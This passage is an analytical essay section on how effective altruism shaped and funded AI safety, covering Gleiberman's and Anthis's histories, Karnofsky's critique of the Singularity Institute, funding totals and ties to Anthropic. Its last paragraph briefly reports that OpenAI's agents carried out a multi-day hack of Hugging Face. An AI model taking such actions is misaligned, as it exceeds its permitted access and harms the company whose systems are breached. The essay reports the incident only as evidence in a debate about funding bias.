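A critic can object that "before effective altruism" is misleading, because some of the people who founded EA were already close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) makes this case in detail. The paper presents early findings from her doctoral research at the University of Antwerp, which Weiss-Blatt drew on. Gleiberman watched effective altruists online for four years without taking part and collected more than 12,000 texts. She analysed 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums: the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian site. She interviewed no one, because she expected members to be much less candid with a researcher than with one another.

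She argues, as Weiss-Blatt later did, that EA used global poverty to recruit people while its core cared about AI. She sees the interest in AI as part of a transhumanist programme to use technology to transcend human limits, and she finds many early connections. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped make its first logo. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with introducing him to ways of comparing health charities, argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives. Beckstead was writing about existential risk while telling journalists about donating to the distant poor.

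These connections are well documented, and they rule out the claim that EA's founders discovered AI risk around 2016. They are weaker evidence of what each person cared about most. Ord and Bostrom's best-known joint paper, for example, is about enhancing human intelligence and has little to do with AI. Gleiberman also prioritised posts by leaders and posts about how to present EA, so she was bound to find a lot of discussion of messaging. She can show that the public and internal messages differed, but it is harder to show from texts alone that the leaders meant one to serve the other. She accepts that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good.

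MacAskill gives a different account in a 2022 passage that Gleiberman quotes, writing that it took him "a long time to come around to longtermism" and that the idea at first left him cold. Gleiberman responds by citing a 2012 post by MacAskill, which noted approvingly that new effective altruists often start with poverty or animals and then find the arguments about existential risk convincing. Both could be true, since a person can think a cause is worth considering, and be glad when others take it up, well before making it his own priority.

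Effective altruists can also reply that the ambiguity is part of the idea. Whether "do the most good" leads to malaria nets or to AI safety depends on whether one assumes that anyone can predictably improve the far future. Giving What We Can's original pledge also fits poorly with Gleiberman's argument, because it committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries and left no room for AI. Karnofsky's remarks about the risks of AI were on GiveWell's public blog, although Gleiberman could fairly say that few donors to malaria charities would have read them.

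Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, gives an account with less design in it. He thinks EA emerged between 2008 and 2012 as at least four overlapping communities converged:

- the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging
- GiveWell, with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna
- Felicifia, whose users included Ord, MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried
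- the Oxford groups, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours

Anthis was a Felicifia user and gives that forum the most attention, although the Oxford groups supplied the movement's name and many of its central organisations. His general picture still fits the other evidence. *How old is the effective altruism movement?* describes a LessWrong contest in December 2010 for the best explanation of the ideas behind EA, which Scott Alexander won. In 2011 Dario Amodei, later the main target of the 2026 memo, was on the first call between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute's work. Tallinn was a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute.

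If Anthis is right, the Singularity Institute was one of the groups that EA grew out of. Counting the institute's founders as early effective altruists, and so saying that effective altruists began organised AI safety work, would credit the movement with something that one of its sources had done years before. Gleiberman's thesis gives even less support to the claim that EA invented AI safety. She thinks EA's core took its agenda from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists of the early 2000s, so on her account people worried about AI helped to shape EA.

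### The wiki page of January 2003

The phrase "effective altruism" seems to support her. On the SL4 wiki's page of that name, a user called Anand argued that donating $1,000 to an AIDS foundation is a good deed, and better than spending it on luxuries for a loved one. But if the donor knows of a use that would help humanity more, and for longer, Anand considered that use more altruistic, even if it is less emotionally satisfying. Anand's best examples were forms of work towards the Singularity, which the page calls "the most effectively altruistic forms of work that one can presently do".

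Most effective altruists would accept the first part of this reasoning. Anand compares causes by their results, discounts the warm feeling of giving, and thinks the choice matters whether a donor has $100 or $100 million. They might not accept the final ranking, because Anand doesn't estimate what Singularity work would cost or how likely it was to succeed. Karnofsky would ask the institute about both seven years later. "Singularity work" also wasn't the same as AI safety. Only a few months earlier, Yudkowsky had still been planning to build the machine without knowing how to make it safe. Anand was therefore ranking the creation of superhuman AI above an AIDS charity, and calling the reasoning effective altruism.

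Gleiberman notes that in 2002 the Singularity Institute and other transhumanists were already using utilitarian calculations to present their goals as the best use of charitable money. In 2007, Yudkowsky wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that anyone who wants "to be an effective altruist" has to think with the part of the brain that processes "unexciting inky zeroes on paper", not just the part that pities an oil-soaked bird. Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) quotes the sentence.

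Yudkowsky was probably right to decline credit for coining the term. Nobody has produced evidence that any of the seventeen people who voted on a name in 2011 had read the wiki page or remembered the blog post. The phrase is also easy to come up with independently. A second user of the SL4 wiki added a note distinguishing "IntuitiveSelfishness" from "EffectiveSelfishness", so people there apparently attached "effective" to motives in general. When Kaufman asked in March 2012 what to call the young movement, he listed eight names already in use, with "Effective Altruism" fifth, and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving".

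The charity evaluators also influenced the people worried about AI. *When Did EA Start?* cites a LessWrong comment from early 2009 in which Anna Salamon explained to Yudkowsky what GiveWell was. By then the Singularity Institute was more than eight years old.

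## Effective altruist money and people in AI safety since 2012

In May 2012, five months after the vote that gave effective altruism its name, Karnofsky (2012) published a long argument against donating to the Singularity Institute. He posted it on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters were most likely to read it.

Karnofsky's first objection was more pessimistic than the institute's own view. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI friendly goals. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's most able people had checked the argument that an AI's goals were friendly, switching it on would still carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

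He also accused the institute of ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the user the result and lets them decide, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action. Nearly all software could run as a tool, and he thought the institute was steering people towards agents, the more dangerous kind. Finally, he thought the institute's scenario relied on so many specific guesses that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would very probably not matter.

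He distrusted the organisation too. Somebody had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating would. But he called reducing extinction risks a promising cause, and suggested that committed donors put money aside for other organisations. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, broadly agreed that the complaints were either correct or that the institute had not clearly answered them.

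Some of Karnofsky's objections have held up better than others. AI companies now sell agents because customers want software that both recommends how to do a task and does it. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, and replied that anyone so reckless wouldn't bother with a theory of friendliness anyway. He was more accurate about testing, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working models.

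### From critic to funder

GiveWell's experimental arm grew into the Open Philanthropy Project, led by Karnofsky and funded mostly by Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2016 it made AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, since people would take precautions. But he considered AI risk an outstanding opportunity for a donor because the stakes were so high and so few people were working on it.

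Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he first came across the problem in 2007 and wondered why hardly any experts seemed concerned. He guessed that they had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain, perhaps the difference between tools and agents. As he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no established field covered the question. The AAAI panel's unexplained scepticism in 2009 fits this account. But his conclusion is also convenient for anyone who wants to disregard sceptical experts, and Karnofsky admitted that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

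His two posts are useful evidence for the growth claim because they describe the field just before Open Philanthropy's money transformed it. He counted only a few organisations that focused on the risks, most of them connected to effective altruism, and credited effective altruists "significantly (though not exclusively)" with the attention the issue had received. The big exception among funders was Elon Musk, who had paid for most of a three-year grant programme for AI researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had helped found.

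In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general funding, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than any group that only studied the risks.

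The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two labs best placed to matter. That judgment was right, and Open Philanthropy was open about the relationships, but this was a very small and closely connected group to decide such a large grant.

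### What the totals count

Estimates of effective altruist money differ mainly because they count different things. Longterm Wiki, relying on an analysis from LessWrong, gives $336 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of everything it gave. Weiss-Blatt's *2023*, in Techdirt, reaches half a billion dollars by starting in 2014 and adding other funders, including the FTX Future Fund. That figure excludes work on near-term concerns such as fairness and privacy, so it covers AI safety in roughly the narrow sense. Her later total of over $1 billion, which Roytburg reported, covers a circle of wealthy donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

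Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its spending has since exceeded all of these totals. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures include security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025 for technical safety research alone. The broader definition is probably why the 2024 AI total is half of Longterm Wiki's eight-year total.

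| Amount | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $336 million | 2017–2024 | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | Longterm Wiki |
| About $500 million | 2014–2023 | Several effective altruist funders, existential risk from AI | Techdirt |
| Over $1 billion | Up to 2025 | A small circle of donors, existential risk from AI | Roytburg |
| $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
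| Over $1 billion (expected) | 2026 | The same categories | Coefficient Giving |

Governments and companies also pay for safety work. The British government started its AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, with £100 million in 2023. Company spending is harder to measure, because making a model reliable is both safety work and product development. Salaries are one clue. The CEO complains in the letter that people Coefficient wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year on company safety teams. A team of 100 people at $2 million each would cost $200 million a year even without computing costs, more than Coefficient gave for technical safety research in 2025. So effective altruist donors may dominate the nonprofit part of the field without paying for most of the field as a whole.

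They also give a lot to other causes. eNCA quoted Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, saying that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years. That was true, but the gap is much smaller in 2026. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced the increase from $175 million. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its own grantmaking, funded mostly by Coefficient, to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025. AI safety and GiveWell's charities will therefore each receive roughly $1 billion from or through Coefficient in 2026. Coefficient also funds health work outside GiveWell, so health is probably still ahead. But Coefficient calls the increase a "one-off surge", and if it ends while AI giving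 stays high, Robinson's statement could soon be out of date.

### Did the money construct the field?

Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of nonprofits, university labs and blogs concerned with existential risk from AI, which she calls an "inflated ecosystem" built from the top down. In Techdirt she writes, following Gleiberman, that many of the grants help effective altruists themselves to build careers and start organisations. She also cites a 2018 post in which the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a "funnel" and said that bringing a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone one stage further.

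The funder's own account is surprisingly close to hers. Its CEO writes that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, at first mostly by paying for talent pipelines and young research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Coefficient's CEO writes that they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly describes wealthy donors spending hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade and creating a pipeline into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

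"Jumpstarted" slightly overstates the case, since the Singularity Institute had existed for 15 years by then and Musk's money arrived at about the same time. The two sides mostly agree about how the field grew but disagree about what follows. Weiss-Blatt infers that the concern is artificial, while Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that leaders "across the political spectrum" share the view that AI poses unprecedented risks. The same CEO's letter gives a very similar account of the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which had almost no organisers until small early grants helped it grow. Housing was already expensive before those grants, so paying the campaigners didn't create the problem.

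### FTX and Anthropic

For most of 2022, effective altruism had a second very rich AI safety funder. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began making grants in February under Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute in 2010. Beckstead and the staff resigned in November, when FTX collapsed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven fraud charges a year later, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

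The collapse of FTX is a rough test of how much AI safety depended on donors. It badly damaged effective altruism, but AI safety kept growing. This isn't strong evidence of independence, because Open Philanthropy kept funding the field and ChatGPT came out the same month. It does suggest that concern about AI can grow while the movement's reputation declines.

The links to Anthropic are closer and have lasted longer. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested about $500 million in 2022, more than all the safety grants in Longterm Wiki's total. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Dario Amodei was already one of Open Philanthropy's science advisers in 2013, when he and Karnofsky met with MIRI, formerly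 the Singularity Institute, to discuss MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists, though eNCA describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. The denials are about what he and his sister believe or call themselves, which nobody else is well placed to check. But the denials alone give a misleading picture of where some of the company's early money, advice and friendships came from. The September memo makes the opposite mistake by treating the friendships as proof of a shared plan.

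Other critics think these ties have made effective altruists too friendly to AI companies. Salon (2024) argued that people who warned of extinction had helped to found the leading companies, provided early money and popularised the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. It therefore placed effective altruism and rationalism "at the very heart of the AGI race since its inception". In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead.

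There is some truth to this. When introducing an interview with Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours disclosed that his marriage gave him a conflict of interest and that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Effective altruist philanthropy may also come to depend on the AI industry's success. In the letter, the CEO expects the AI boom to bring "a surge of new philanthropy", and according to the July announcement about GiveWell, much of the anticipated future money depends on the value of extremely volatile assets. If AI companies slowed down and became less valuable, effective altruist charities might have less to spend, which could make it harder for the movement to press for a slowdown.

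Coefficient Giving removed one direct financial incentive in October 2026, when it announced that it would immediately give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it got from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies. The rule doesn't cover its donors' own investments or change its grantees' hopes for gifts from people who have become rich at AI companies.

Both criticisms can be partly right. Some effective altruists have helped to build AI companies and others have campaigned to restrain them, so there is evidence both for Salon's claim that the movement speeds the industry up and for the administration's claim that it holds the industry back.

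### Would people worry without the donors?

If the donors stopped giving tomorrow, many nonprofits would shrink or close. Government institutes and company safety teams would carry on but would lose a source of recruits. Public worry would probably change least, because until recently little of the money went towards creating it. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls videos for a general audience a change of strategy after a decade of persuading elite institutions. ControlAI, one of the campaign groups now trying this, got just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million from a single collaboration that it paid for. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". They worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

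The *Politico* poll complicates his point, because the risk that 63% of Americans took seriously was the end of humanity, which is what the billionaires talk about. The poll shows that the concern has spread far beyond effective altruists, who are a tiny fraction of the population, but it can't show where respondents got the idea. Some may have heard it from people whose work effective altruists funded, and others may have got it from *The Terminator*.

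AI researchers are better judges than the public, but effective altruist money has also funded evidence about their views. Adelstein said that even AI developers see a few-percent chance of human extinction. In the 2023 edition of the survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records a $345,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the expert survey. The grant doesn't determine how researchers answer, and most have no obvious reason to please the funder. But whoever designs a survey chooses the questions, and researchers who already worry about extinction may be more likely to reply.

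Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he changed his mind because of what recent systems could do. By then, arguments about losing control of AI had been circulating for decades. Effective altruists had helped to spread them and may have influenced him, but his main evidence was the technology he had spent his career developing.

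### From funding to falsity

The dismissal claim needs an argument that runs from the donors to the conclusion that AI isn't dangerous. Spelled out, it would go something like this:

1. Effective altruist donors paid for most of the work on AI catastrophe.
2. Without their money, few people would take the danger seriously.
3. If few people would believe something without a donor's money, everyone else can ignore it.
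4. So everyone else can ignore the danger.

The first premise is plausible for nonprofits over the past decade, but uncertain once company and government work is included. The second is a guess about what would have happened without the movement. Some of the movement's admirers accept it as readily as its enemies do. Brandes, for example, said much the same thing as a compliment. But Turing, Wiener and Good took the danger seriously before there was any effective altruist funding, and someone would very likely have returned to the subject once machines could hold a conversation.

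The third premise is the genetic fallacy in another form. Critics can instead defend a claim about bias. Donors who think AI is dangerous will tend to support people who agree with them, often without meaning to. Suppose 100 researchers study the risk, and 50 are worried and 50 are not. If donors renew the grants of 80% of the worried researchers and 20% of the others, 40 worried and 10 unworried researchers remain. Anyone who counts their opinions will find a majority of four to one, even though the evidence was evenly balanced and no one lied.

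Coefficient Giving says in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it wants global health to become less dependent on any single funder, "including us", partly to reduce the risk of groupthink. It also says that global health already has a deeper range of funders than many of the other fields it supports. If groupthink is a risk in global health, where the Gates Foundation and Wellcome also give large sums, it should be a bigger risk in AI safety.

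This is a good reason to give less weight to the number of AI safety researchers who are worried, and to ask which questions nobody has paid them to study. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a particular result that outsiders can check. For example, OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety lab, helped to investigate it independently, and Coefficient Giving is giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the grant affected how the investigators interpreted the hack, but whether the hack happened did not depend on who funded them.
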